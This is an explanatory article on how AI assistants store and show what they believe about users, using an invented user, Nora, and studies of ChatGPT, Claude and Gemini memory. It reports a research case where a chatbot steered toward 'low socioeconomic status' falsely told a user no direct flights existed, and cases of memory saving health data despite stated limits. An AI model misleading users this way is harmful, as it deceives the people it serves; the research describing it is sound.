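# Transparency of AI Memory and Reasoning for End Users

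## Where an assistant's beliefs about a person are held

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are conversational programs built around a large language model, which produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Many assistants now keep notes on their users. If someone mentions a nut allergy in March, the assistant may leave nuts out of a recipe in May. Assistants also infer things that users never told them, and some show part of the reasoning that comes before an answer. Transparency for end users means that they can read what the assistant believes about them and find out why it answered as it did.

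How much a user can see of an assistant's beliefs about them depends on where those beliefs are stored. Some are ordinary text, which anyone could read if the company displayed it. The rest are numbers, with no wording. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes two popular mistakes about this. Some people picture a diary that learns from every chat, and others assume that each reply starts from zero. Lin recommends asking where a particular product stores information and how it reuses it.

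### An invented example

Nora, an invented user, writes to an assistant after midnight. She asks for a week of gluten-free dinners and mentions a hospital appointment on Thursday. The assistant stores one memory entry, "eats gluten-free". It infers from the diet, the appointment and the late hour that she may be ill. Somewhere in its computation it also classes her as a non-expert, which it never tells her, and so gives her simpler answers than it might have.

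Nora can probably find the diet entry on a settings page. The suspected illness and the judgement that she is not an expert are harder to find because they are held elsewhere in the system.

### The four places

| Place | Form | How long it lasts | In Nora's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Numbers | Until the company trains or adopts another model | A general link between gluten-free diets and coeliac disease |
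| Context window | Text | As long as the product keeps including it in the model's input | Her messages, the time if the product supplies it, any memory entry it has fetched |
| Memory store | Text, in today's products | Until the user or the system removes or rewrites it | "eats gluten-free" |
| Activations | Numbers | The computation of an answer | The judgement that she is a non-expert |

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Lin calls their content a lossy, biased compression of the training data. The weights stay fixed while people use the product, so Nora's messages can reach a model's weights only if the company keeps its logs and trains a later model on them.

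The weights may still hold information about a named person who appears on the web. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, ran studies with 303 residents of the European Union and found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, produced 11 of 50 personal features with at least 60 percent accuracy, including gender, hair colour and languages. Some of this is surely guesswork from the name itself. That could include even the rarer traits the paper notes the model got right, such as blue eyes, which are more common than the world average among people with northern European names. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes these associations as statistical, with rarely mentioned people blurred into groups and details sometimes made up. An assistant's memory settings control what the product saved from conversations, not what the weights contain.

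The context window is all the text a model receives when it produces an answer. It includes the company's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or memory entries the product has fetched. All of this text is readable in principle, but it is temporary. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that context does not automatically become long-term memory. Once Nora's appointment drops out of the window, the model loses access to it unless the product has copied it somewhere else or brings the old conversation back.

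The memory store is the "somewhere else". It sits outside the model, and products differ in how much of it they let a person see. *NextMem* (2026) sets out the usual arrangement formally. In slightly simplified notation, the model first writes a note $m$ from the current input $s$:

$$m = \text{LLM}(\theta;\; p_{\text{extract}} \,\|\, s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $p_{\text{extract}}$ is an instruction to extract what is worth keeping, and the double bar joins pieces of text. On a later occasion the model writes a search query, the store returns matching notes $c$, and the product adds them to the input:

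$$f(s) = \text{LLM}(\theta;\; p_{\text{instruct}} \,\|\, s \,\|\, c)$$

The weights $\theta$ are the same in both lines, so the model has not learned about Nora the way it learns from training. The entry "eats gluten-free" affects the model's output only when the search selects it and it appears again as text in the context window.

Activations are the numbers that the model computes on the way from this text to its next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe this computation in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer changes these lists and moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model then predicts the next token using only the last token's list at the last layer. Any information about Nora that affects the next word must therefore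 pass through the activations, whether it came from the weights, her messages or the memory store.

These numbers have no labels. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined an open model in which the list for one token at one layer is 5,120 numbers long. The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers, to read a user's apparent education and social status from such lists. They also changed the numbers directly. The chatbot had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after they shifted its activations towards "low socioeconomic status", it claimed that no direct flights were available. This is good evidence that numbers of this kind can change an answer. It is weaker evidence that the model forms a picture of its user unprompted. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined the probes and found that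 the surface wording of the conversations predicted the same attributes almost as well, which leaves open whether the model has such a picture. The assistant's judgement that Nora is a non-expert is therefore an assumption of the example, and no one has documented such a judgement in a commercial product.

The table's entry for the memory store could also change, because researchers are building memories that hold user information as numbers from the start. *MemDefrag* (2026) groups these into parametric memory, which is stored in the model's weights, and latent memory, which is stored in internal representations such as activations and the cached computations of earlier text. *Route to Remember* (2026) trained a user's facts into a model's weights. This worked well for recent material, but the model lost facts as they aged and could not detect when a fact had never been recorded. The paper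 therefore proposes keeping a text store as well and checking answers from the weights against it. If companies adopted weight-based memory without the text store, users would have no written record to read.

### Observed facts and inferred beliefs

An observed fact comes directly from the user or from a connected source, such as a calendar. An inferred belief is a conclusion the system draws that nobody stated. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, describe the difference as two hops. The first extracts explicit facts from a person's messages, and the second derives further attributes from those facts. In their example, a woman asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. She has said nothing about her role at work, her relationship with her manager or her health, but a model can plausibly guess at all three from general knowledge of workplaces.

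Nora's appointment is an observed fact, and her possible illness is an inferred belief. "Eats gluten-free" is also an inference, though a small one that is easy to mistake for a fact. She only asked for gluten-free dinners, and she may be cooking them for someone else.

Some real memory entries are also inferences. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries from people who had donated their ChatGPT histories, using a language model to grade each entry against everything the user had written. The model graded 77 percent as direct statements or paraphrases, 14 percent as logical inferences, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. The last figure may be too high, because the model could not see files that users had uploaded. One of the weakly supported entries was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT had stored after a request for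 "bands like Nirvana". Roughly one entry in five was thus a conclusion of some kind, but readers can't tell this from the grammar, because "User likes Nirvana" has the same form as an entry that copies the user's own words.

### What "believes" means here

Lin holds that language models have no unified beliefs or intentions, and that words like "belief" should be reserved for carefully specified functional roles. Here, a belief about a person means information, stored or computed, that represents something about them and can shape the assistant's answers. This use of the word does not imply awareness or conviction.

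*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a stricter test for belief, borrowed from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Under this behavioural test, a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. The test suits general knowledge, such as the capital of France, but it suits Nora's case badly because the assistant might deny having judged her a non-expert and keep simplifying.

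A broader approach looks at whether the supposed belief predicts what a model does across many situations. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, took 500 cases in each of three domains and asked models for 16 different outputs on every case, including stated probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then inferred a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1 from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision $a_j$ their main model has the form

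$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \cdot \text{logit}(z)$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The formula allows the chance of a "yes" to move in only one direction as $z$ rises, which stops the hidden number from accommodating any behaviour whatever. For highly capable models the predictions ranked the held-out outputs correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Less capable models did much worse.

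One of the three domains is close to Nora's situation because the model had to decide from a patient's details whether to test for chronic kidney disease. A strong model can therefore reasonably be said to hold something like a belief about a person's health. Smolin and Wilder also found that the inferred belief shifts as the model reasons, so it can belong to one run of the model on one text and need not be a lasting property of the model. They did not test beliefs about the person typing.

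### Four tests of a readable belief

Suppose the assistant does show Nora a page of its beliefs about her. The page's usefulness depends on four things: completeness (whether it includes all the beliefs), accuracy (whether they are true of her), traceability (whether she can see where each one came from) and causal relevance (whether they affect the assistant's answers).

A page that lists every stored entry, such as "eats gluten-free", may still be incomplete. It can omit the assistant's inferences that the person may have an illness and is not an expert, because these are not in the memory store. It would be unreasonable to expect a list of every number the model computes, but a workable standard is that the page should cover all stored entries and any inference that alters the answers.

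Accuracy is a sensible test because, as *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues, truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs in particular. Accuracy here means truth about the person, whereas the grades in the ChatGPT study measure how well a belief matches the conversation. "User likes Nirvana" has weak support in the request but may well be true. A belief can also match the conversation and be false, as when one participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues pasted in a job description and the system took a detail from it to be true of the participant.

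Those researchers asked 18 ChatGPT users to rate 215 inferences that a research tool had drawn from their own chat histories. The users rated 166 of them (77 percent) as accurate. That figure doesn't show the error rate of any product, because participants had picked about half of the inferences themselves and the tool was not a commercial assistant. The finding that accurate beliefs can be unwelcome applies more easily to products. Participants considered 23 of the 166 accurate inferences not useful for the system to know.

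Traceability requires provenance, a record of where an entry came from and when and how the system wrote it. The same research tool linked each inference to the facts behind it, and each fact to the message that contained it. Such a link would take Nora from "eats gluten-free" to her request for dinners. If she is cooking for her brother and eats bread herself, the entry is traceable but inaccurate, and she can use the link to see how the mistake arose.

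Causal relevance corresponds to a condition that Herrmann and Levinstein call "use". A representation is belief-like only to the extent that the model uses it to produce its output, and one way to check is to change the representation and see whether the output changes. The equivalent for a memory entry is a counterfactual test, such as deleting "eats gluten-free", asking the same question again and comparing the answers. The result depends on the question, since deleting the entry may change a pasta recipe but not advice about a train journey. The entry then fails the test for the train journey, even if it is accurate and traceable.

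By contrast, the assistant's judgement that Nora is not an expert affects nearly every answer she gets, but no page lists it and no record shows what prompted it. The judgement is also wrong if she is a pharmacist.

Legibility is how well a person can read and understand what an assistant shows them. Nora can understand "Eats gluten-free" but not a column of 5,120 numbers. Auditability is whether someone can use records to reconstruct and check what a system stored, used and did, such as which entries the product placed in the context window when Nora asked about dinners. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour. In Nora's case, this would include finding out whether the activations contain a judgement that she is a non-expert.

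## How an assistant decides what to write down about a person

Nora's message mentioned a diet and an appointment, and its timing showed she was up late. The assistant saved only the diet to memory. A language model makes that choice in today's products, under instructions from the company. Products differ in when the model chooses, how much of the user's history it draws on, and whether it later reviews what it wrote.

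### What triggers a note

ChatGPT's first memory feature, which OpenAI began testing in February 2024, wrote notes during chats. The software developer Willison (2024) published the instruction behind it. Under that instruction, the model selected what to save and sent it to a tool called `bio`. The note then appeared in the context window of later conversations. The instruction did not require a date, source or degree of certainty, so each note contained only the sentence the model wrote.

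According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or "let it pick up details itself". For example, a parent who mentioned that their toddler loved jellyfish might later get a jellyfish on a birthday card. A later OpenAI help page, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, defines saved memories more narrowly, as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember.

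Records from real accounts contradict the narrower description. Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 donated memory entries from 65 people in a group of 80 regular ChatGPT users, all of whom had requested their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The researchers searched the user message behind each entry for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". They found one in 84 cases, or 4 percent, and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96 percent unprompted.

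A keyword search could undercount requests because it misses those in other words, such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", but a larger sample suggests that the true share is no higher. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella collected 12,112 entries from 766 of the more than 1,200 people who had donated their ChatGPT exports, and had GPT-5 label each entry. GPT-5 found signs of an explicit request in 0.6 percent of them. The two figures differ several-fold, but both indicate that users rarely ask ChatGPT to make the notes it keeps.

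The model was still selective. The conversations that produced the 2,050 entries contained 22,971 user messages, or about one entry for every eleven messages. The overall rate must be lower, because this count leaves out conversations that produced no entries.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a different way of writing memories, which it calls dreaming. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a new version, describes a background process that builds a picture of the user from many conversations, without a cue from the user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that memory can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. A remembered detail may therefore come from an email that the user never discussed with ChatGPT.

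Anthropic's assistant, Claude, used to summarise conversations after they ended. Since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude has added topics to memory during the chat. If a user mentions that a project deadline has moved to September, Claude uses the new date in the next conversation.

When an assistant takes notes affects what it records. If a user named Nora mentions an appointment on Thursday, a model that takes notes during the chat must judge immediately whether the appointment will matter again, and it may well leave it out. A background process can wait until Nora has mentioned hospitals in several later chats, then combine those mentions and write something about her health that no single message would have supported.

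### From message to entry

Companies limit what their assistants save about a person. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. By default, Anthropic's Claude does not save information about topics such as health, religion, politics or gender identity. Users can turn these topics on, and they then see a notice each time Claude saves something about one. Even then, Claude does not save some information, including government identity numbers, criminal history and immigration status.

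In an Anthropic example close to Nora's case, Claude will remember a gluten allergy for meal planning only after the user has switched sensitive topics on. Nora never mentioned an allergy, so the model has to infer why she wants gluten-free food before it can apply the rule. Under the default setting, it may save "eats gluten-free" if it treats her request as a matter of taste, but it should save nothing if it treats the request as a matter of health.

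The studies of ChatGPT exports suggest that such rules usually hold but fail often enough to matter. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to check each entry against the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data in 28 percent of entries and "special category" data, the law's term for specially protected information such as health or religion, in 7 percent. Health accounted for 61 percent of the special category entries, or roughly 4 percent of all entries, and 35 percent of participants had health information in memory. The exception for requests may cover some of these entries. The labels are also rough, since GPT-4o's matched the human annotators' only 74 percent of the time on average.

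Garimella found that about 65 percent of entries held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. This is compatible with the 28 percent, because a name or an employer counts as personal data even when it is harmless. Twenty-three entries amounted to medical records, and some of these listed drugs and doses. One entry held the username and password for a student's database. Another 5.8 percent identified people other than the user, such as children, ex-partners and colleagues, who had no way of knowing. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass that took a few hours and warns that some results may be wrong.

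In the smaller study, 52 percent of entries contained psychological information. Some of these entries are intimate, including one about a user's fear of failure in career decisions. But the category is broad. The researchers sorted the psychological entries by kind of mental state, and 73 percent contained "desires", which they defined to include any preference, so a liking for short answers could qualify. The 52 percent figure is better evidence that ChatGPT records what people want than that it analyses their character.

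Profiles that an assistant writes in the background describe more of a person's character, judging by the only one that its subject has published at length. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) prompted ChatGPT to print the summary of him it was using. ChatGPT had written that he "frequently cross-validates information", has "strong technical expertise" in software, and is an avid birdwatcher particularly fond of pelicans. The summary also included statistics, such as his average message length and the share of his recent messages that counted as "good interaction quality" (25 percent), and gave his local hour as 6.

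This is one account from 2025, and a model asked to print its input may not reproduce it exactly. Still, the profile is relevant to two parts of Nora's example. The hour of the night can reach a model as text, and a background process may write down a judgement of someone's expertise, which in Nora's case exists only in activations.

### Why a grounded entry can be false

Dash and colleagues report that 84 percent of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said, and they take this as a sign of faithful recording. The measure behind the figure compares words. For an entry $m$ and a history $h$, it is

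$$\text{overlap}(m, h) = \frac{\text{number of words in } m \text{ that also occur in } h}{\text{number of words in } m}$$

The average was 84 percent when $h$ was everything the user had written plus the earlier memories, but 47 percent when $h$ was only the message that triggered the entry.

An entry can have high overlap with a person's message and still be false, because overlap doesn't measure whom the words describe. Suppose Nora had written, "My brother eats gluten-free, so what can I cook for him?" Both words of the entry "eats gluten-free" appear in her message, so the overlap is 100 percent, but the entry is wrong about Nora because the words describe her brother.

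Counting earlier memories as part of the history is also a problem because a mistake ChatGPT has written down can then count as support for a later entry that repeats it. The researchers suspect that old memories shape new ones, citing a rise in overlap from 70 to 84 percent when they widened the history from the current conversation to all past ones. That is weak evidence, since a longer text contains more words and would raise the overlap anyway.

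A language model also graded the same entries. Its grades are a better check because they depend on meaning, but they too are based only on comparing each entry with what the user typed.

Even a true entry may not be worth keeping. One entry that received the top grade recorded that the user had "reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House in their model". It was presumably correct but useful only for a short time.

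### Merging, rewriting and expiry

A list of saved notes goes out of date. The model could update or delete entries during a chat, but in practice users had to maintain the list. Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* quotes OpenAI's example of two conflicting entries, "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". Each was true when the user said it, but unless the list shows which came later, a model has no basis for deciding whether to suggest a long run.

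Dreaming deals with this by reviewing the stored memories as a whole. In OpenAI's example, the memory "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This helps the assistant avoid recommending restaurants in Singapore to someone who has flown home. But if the system changed the memory only because the date had passed, it inferred that the user went from her statement that she planned to go. If she cancelled the trip without mentioning it, the updated memory is false, although the original was a true record of her plan. The same error could occur on Friday if the assistant had recorded Nora's Thursday appointment.

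The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that OpenAI compared three generations of ChatGPT's memory by asking questions that required remembered information. The score for using a fact about the user correctly rose from 41.5 percent for the 2024 system to 67.9 percent in 2025 and 82.8 percent in 2026. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4 to 71.3 percent. The score on questions whose right answer changes over time rose from 52.2 percent in 2025 to 75.1 percent.

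These are large gains, though ChatGPT still got about one in four time-sensitive questions wrong. OpenAI also ran the tests itself, and they measured only ChatGPT's answers. A question about camera equipment tests whether ChatGPT recalls the user's camera, but not how many other statements in the profile are false or which ones the user would rather the system had never written.

According to The Decoder, the change also replaces the list of separate facts with a prose profile in categories such as work and travel. Merging facts removes contradictions, but a single sentence may now draw on a dozen conversations, which makes it harder to trace its sources.

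| | ChatGPT saved memories (from 2024) | ChatGPT dreaming (2025 to 2026) | Claude topic files (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model writes | During a chat, on request or on its own judgement | In the background, from many chats | During a chat |
| What it writes | Separate short notes | A profile, which it keeps revising | Short files, one per topic |
| How entries change | The model or the user edits a note, and conflicts can remain | The process merges and rewrites, including when a date has passed | The model adds new information, and the user can edit |
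| When entries end | When the user or the model deletes them | When the process no longer finds them useful, or the user removes them | When the user deletes or resets them |

Both ChatGPT designs remain in use because OpenAI lets some users switch back to saved memories. The settings pages may not match what the system holds. None of the companies sets a fixed lifetime for ordinary entries in any of the three designs, so a note about a user's gluten-free week in spring can still affect the recipes an assistant suggests in autumn.

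### A design that keeps the doubt

The products store conclusions as ordinary sentences, but a memory could hold much more. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that watches what a person does on a computer and writes statements about them, which together form a general user model. The system bases these statements on observations, such as screenshots, notifications or emails, each with a source, a time and an identifier.

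The program handles a new observation in five steps:

1. A vision model turns a screenshot into a written description of what is on the screen and what the user is doing.
2. An audit step asks what kind of information this is and whether the user would expect the system to have it. It should block a bank password, for example.
3. A language model writes out its reasoning about the observation, then a proposition (a statement about the user) and a confidence score from 1 to 10, which the program converts to a scale from 0 to 1.
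4. The program searches for earlier propositions on the same subject.
5. The language model compares old and new, and may rewrite the proposition with a new score.

The paper's main example is an invitation to a friend's wedding. The proposition "User is invited to friend's wedding" gets a confidence of 1.0, because the invitation is visible on the screen. "User needs to buy or rent a suit for the wedding" gets 0.4, because nobody has said so, and the user might own a suit or decline the invitation. ChatGPT's list of saved memories could have stated both with equal confidence. In the paper's system, the score distinguishes the observed fact from the inference. The system also stores the supporting observations and written reasoning with each proposition.

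The score is only useful if it tracks the truth. To test this, the researchers built models from the last 200 emails of 18 people, and each participant judged ten propositions from the full system. They rated 76 percent as accurate, and every proposition with the highest confidence was correct. The researchers then computed the Brier score, a standard measure of how well stated probabilities match outcomes:

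$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the confidence in a proposition, and $y_i$ is 1 if the participant judged it true and 0 if not. A score of 0 is perfect, and assigning every proposition a confidence of 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. The full system scored 0.17. A version that could not search its earlier propositions scored 0.36, although its propositions were about as accurate.

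The paper calls the full system well calibrated, which seems generous. Since 76 percent of the propositions were true, giving every one a confidence of 0.76 would produce a Brier score of about 0.18. On this rough comparison, the system's individual confidence scores added little. In a second study, five people ran the program on their computers for five days. They judged 79 percent of the propositions accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that would result from giving every proposition a confidence of 0.5.

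In both studies, the errors came mostly from too little confidence. The model is instructed to rate how much evidence supports the proposition and to be conservative, which helps explain why a guess from thin evidence gets a low score even when it is right. This is the safer way for a memory to err, but it means that the 0.4 for the suit should not be read as a 40% chance of being true. A low score mainly reflects indirect evidence, so it is less informative than a high one.

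Revision can also make a score misleading. In one of the paper's examples, the model had recorded that the user "periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6 out of 10. It then recorded, also at 6, that he had sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The merged proposition, that he "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", received the maximum score of 10. Two observations support a habit better than one, but "regularly distracted" claims more than either original proposition did.

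Old propositions fade. Each one has a decay value $\alpha$, and the program reduces its relevance $r$ in a search as its age in days, $a$, increases:

$$\tilde{r} = r \cdot e^{-2\alpha a}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, relevance falls to 37 percent after one day. The paper describes the scale inconsistently. It assigns 1.0 to the fact that the user is a PhD student, as an example of slow decay, but in the formula 1.0 would cut relevance to 14 percent after one day. The idea is still sound, because the fact that someone is a student should stay relevant longer than the fact that they are debugging a program. Propositions stay in the store as their relevance falls, and even when their confidence drops to zero, though searches ignore those with zero confidence by default.

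Participants in the email study marked 7 of the 180 propositions the system recorded as violating their privacy. One participant complained that a proposition the system had rated with fairly high confidence came from a phishing email, so an outsider's text had become a statement about the user. In the screen study, participants showed little interest in plain facts about their jobs but reacted strongly to judgements, which they had all marked as correct. One felt "so validated" by a proposition suggesting that unread messages were causing them stress, while another found such statements judgemental.

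### What Nora's entry leaves out

A general user model might store Nora's diet as follows. The values are invented.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposition | Nora eats gluten-free |
| Confidence | 0.7 |
| Observation | Message on Tuesday at 00:20, asking for a week of gluten-free dinners |
| Reasoning | A whole week of meals suggests a regular diet |
| Decay | Slow |

The assistant in the example wrote only "eats gluten-free".

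Dropping the confidence score does more than hide a doubt, because later inferences start from the entry. Suppose that, given Nora's message, there is a 30 percent chance that she has coeliac disease, a 40 percent chance that she avoids gluten for some other reason, and a 30 percent chance that she is cooking for someone else. Once the system treats "eats gluten-free" as settled, the last possibility disappears. The chance of coeliac disease becomes

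$$\frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.40} \approx 0.43$$

It has risen from 30 to 43 percent even though Nora has said nothing new. A background process that combines the entry with her hospital appointment would start from the inflated figure.

The date matters because an entry that says what Nora "eats" will stay in the present tense, even though she may have been trying the diet for only a week. A product can attach a timestamp to an entry, and the background profile that Willison obtained gave date ranges for many of its statements. For example, the statement about his fondness for pelicans was based on chats between June and October 2024, so a reader in May 2025 could at least see that the evidence was seven months old.

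OpenAI said in 2024 that ChatGPT's memories "aren't linked to specific conversations", but Dash and colleagues used identifiers in the exported data to trace each memory back to the message that triggered it. ChatGPT's records therefore contained the link, although the note did not.

Rival explanations are the hardest to keep, and even the general user model has no way to record them as rivals. Its confidence of 0.7 implies a 30 percent chance that the proposition is wrong, but doesn't indicate what would be true instead. The model could store "Nora cooks for someone who avoids gluten" as a separate proposition, but nothing in the design would mark the two as alternatives, so the same request for dinners could raise the confidence of both. A person taking notes might have written "wants gluten-free dinners, not clear who for", which is shorter than the table and closer to what Nora said.

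## What memory pages, summaries and files let a person see

The note on Nora's diet can only help her if she can find it. Most assistants now have a settings page for memory. Some of these pages show the stored entries, while others show an overview written by a model, which may leave the diet out or reword it. She could also ask the assistant what it knows about her.

### Stored text, summaries and replies

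When a memory is stored as text, Nora reads the same words that the product will later place in the context window. She may not learn why the assistant wrote "eats gluten-free", but no other model has reworded the entry before she sees it.

A memory summary is a new piece of writing. In the earlier notation, a model receives the stored material $M$ with an instruction to describe it:

$$\text{summary} = \text{LLM}(\theta;\; p_{\text{summarise}} \,\|\, M)$$

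An overview shorter than $M$ has to omit some details, and the model determines which. The model can also add claims that the entries don't support. Given "eats gluten-free" and "has a hospital appointment on Thursday", it might write that Nora "manages a health condition through diet". She could then reasonably conclude that the assistant had stored a diagnosis.

Some products put the summary itself into the context window. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes an older design, still in use on Enterprise plans, in which Claude rewrites a synthesis of the user's chats every 24 hours and uses it as context for new conversations. Reading this kind of summary is close to reading stored text, because the user sees the same words the model gets. It is still a poor record of the conversations because it omits most of what they contained.

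When Nora asks "What do you know about me?", the model answers as it would any other question, using her message and whatever notes the product has fetched. If the product searches for notes related to her message, it may miss the one about gluten, because such a general question has no obvious connection with gluten. If the product supplies a whole profile every time, the model may still mention only part of it.

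GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini Memory* (2026) recommends this method to German users of Gemini, Google's assistant. According to the blog, Gemini first lists only what is relevant and adds more each time the user asks. This is an enthusiast's report, not a test, but it suggests that the first reply can look complete when it isn't.

A reply can also contain things that no entry supports. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns that language models can hallucinate, presenting inaccurate information as fact. The model may also draw a new inference while it answers. If Nora has just discussed the dinners and the appointment and then asks what the assistant knows about her, it might tell her that she has coeliac disease. She couldn't tell from the reply whether it had drawn that conclusion months earlier or just then.

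### ChatGPT, before and after it had a summary page

By the spring of 2025, ChatGPT had begun to build a profile of users from their past chats. Users could browse the older saved notes in the settings, but the new profile had no such page, so they could read it only through ChatGPT's replies. Willison noticed the profile by accident when he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and ChatGPT added a sign for Half Moon Bay, the California town where he lives.

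Willison read the profile ChatGPT had written of him by using a prompt that another user had shared. With it, he asked for the "complete and verbatim" text under four of the profile's section headings, such as "Helpful User Insights". Few people would have guessed those headings. The contents gave him "a little bit of comfort", because he had worried that a few silly conversations would dominate the profile, but the model had mostly summarised him sensibly. He still objected that ChatGPT was adding the material to his chats without his permission.

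ChatGPT now has a memory summary, which users can open under the personalisation settings if their account has the feature. OpenAI calls it a "high-level view" and says it doesn't include everything ChatGPT remembers. It may leave out details that are less relevant, are "unsuitable for the summary" or come from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually.

Any summary has to leave out less relevant details. Leaving out "unsuitable" ones is more troubling, because the help page does not define the word. If it covers sensitive matters, the summary would omit a suspected illness, which is the kind of belief Nora would most want to check. The summary also excludes some sources, so a detail from a connected email account could affect an answer without appearing in it.

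The older list of saved memories, which some users can still choose, shows the exact wording of each entry, and on some plans users can search and sort it. But if "Reference chat history" is on, ChatGPT can also use information from past conversations that is not on the list. The summary covers more sources, but its wording is less exact.

### Claude's topics

Anthropic makes a stronger promise than OpenAI. It tells users that they can see "exactly what Claude remembers" in the memory settings, which list everything by topic. Users can read, change or delete each topic. If "eats gluten-free" is in Claude's memory, Nora should find it under one of the topics.

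The promise depends on what counts as remembering. On paid plans, Claude can also search the user's past chats, and users can turn this off with a separate setting. If Claude never saved the hospital appointment as a memory, Nora wouldn't find it under any topic. But if she later asked Claude to look up what they had discussed that week, the search could bring the appointment back into the context window. The list can therefore be a complete record of memory without covering everything Claude can find out about her. Each project, a workspace for related chats, also has its own memory.

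A user's employer may be able to read the entries too. Anthropic states that on Team and Enterprise plans, account owners cannot view or edit a member's individual memories, but administrators can export memory along with the organisation's conversations. An employee should probably not treat the topics page as private.

### Gemini's Memory summary

In January 2026 Google launched Personal Intelligence, a set of features that use personal information to tailor Gemini's answers. Users could connect Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*), but they had less opportunity to read what Gemini had learned. On the German settings page that GoogleWatchBlog describes, users could open the instructions they had given Gemini. For what Gemini had learned on its own, the page showed only a sentence explaining that Gemini learns from past chats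 and an option to delete the chat history.

The instructions are stored text. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* includes the example "Remember that I don't own a car". Users already know most of what is on a page of such items, because they asked Gemini to save them. The learned material, which is more informative, was missing.

*Gemini 'Personal snapshot' will make it a breeze to review* (Android Authority, June 2026) reported on an unfinished feature in the code of Google's Android app. Tapping "Personal snapshot" sent Gemini the question "What do you know about me?", so the feature was only a shortcut to a reply and had the same weaknesses as any other reply.

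The feature that reached users in November has a different name, Memory summary, and its own page. According to *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026), the page sorts details into categories such as relationships, work and interests, and users can edit or delete them and see a history of changes. Google limits the feature to adults in the United States who have a paid plan and use Gemini in English, but Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the country, in a browser but not in the mobile app. Gemini may therefore store similar information about two people when only one of them has access to the page.

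Gemini's Memory summary is generated text, although users can edit it. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes Gemini producing a bulleted list of "major details" when the user opens the page. The reviewer in TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* got paragraphs instead, and suspected that they left a lot out. He also found that the summary confused his real interests with experiments he had run in Gemini.

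The summary may not cover the connected apps either. Davies (2026) describes it in *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary* as a snapshot of what Gemini remembers from conversations. If Nora's hospital sent an appointment confirmation to her Gmail account, Gemini might use it in an answer even though the summary never mentioned the appointment. Google's *Personal Intelligence* says only that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it used from connected sources, and suggests asking for more information if it doesn't.

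The history of changes shows users when Gemini added or modified a detail. GoogleWatchBlog recommends asking Gemini which conversation a detail came from, but Gemini's reply is not a record and could be wrong.

### Separate entries and local files

The French company Mistral added memories to its assistant Le Chat in September 2025. At launch, it presented them as entries that users could view, edit and delete, and said the system should skip sensitive or short-lived information. These entries are closer to ChatGPT's saved memories than to a summary.

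OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, takes the idea further. An agent is a program that carries out tasks with the help of a language model. As of early 2026, OpenClaw's documentation describes its memory as a folder of Markdown files on the user's machine, which are ordinary text with a few symbols for headings and lists. A file called MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and preferences, while dated files hold notes from each day. The agent can build a search index from these files, but the files are the master copy. Nora could open them in any text editor, without a settings page or the company's permission.

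| Product | Kind of view | Stated omissions | Sensitive topics | Can the user edit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory summary | Generated summary | Less relevant or "unsuitable" details, and some sources | Can appear if the user has shared them | Yes, by entering corrections |
| ChatGPT saved memories | Stored text | Information that ChatGPT draws from past chats | Can appear if the user has shared them | Yes, where the control is available |
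| Claude topics | Stored text | None within memory, but Claude can search past chats separately | Off by default, and Claude never saves some kinds | Yes |
| Gemini Memory summary | Generated summary | Shows "major details", according to Engadget | Can include health details, as in Engadget's example of lactose intolerance | Yes, line by line or by asking Gemini |
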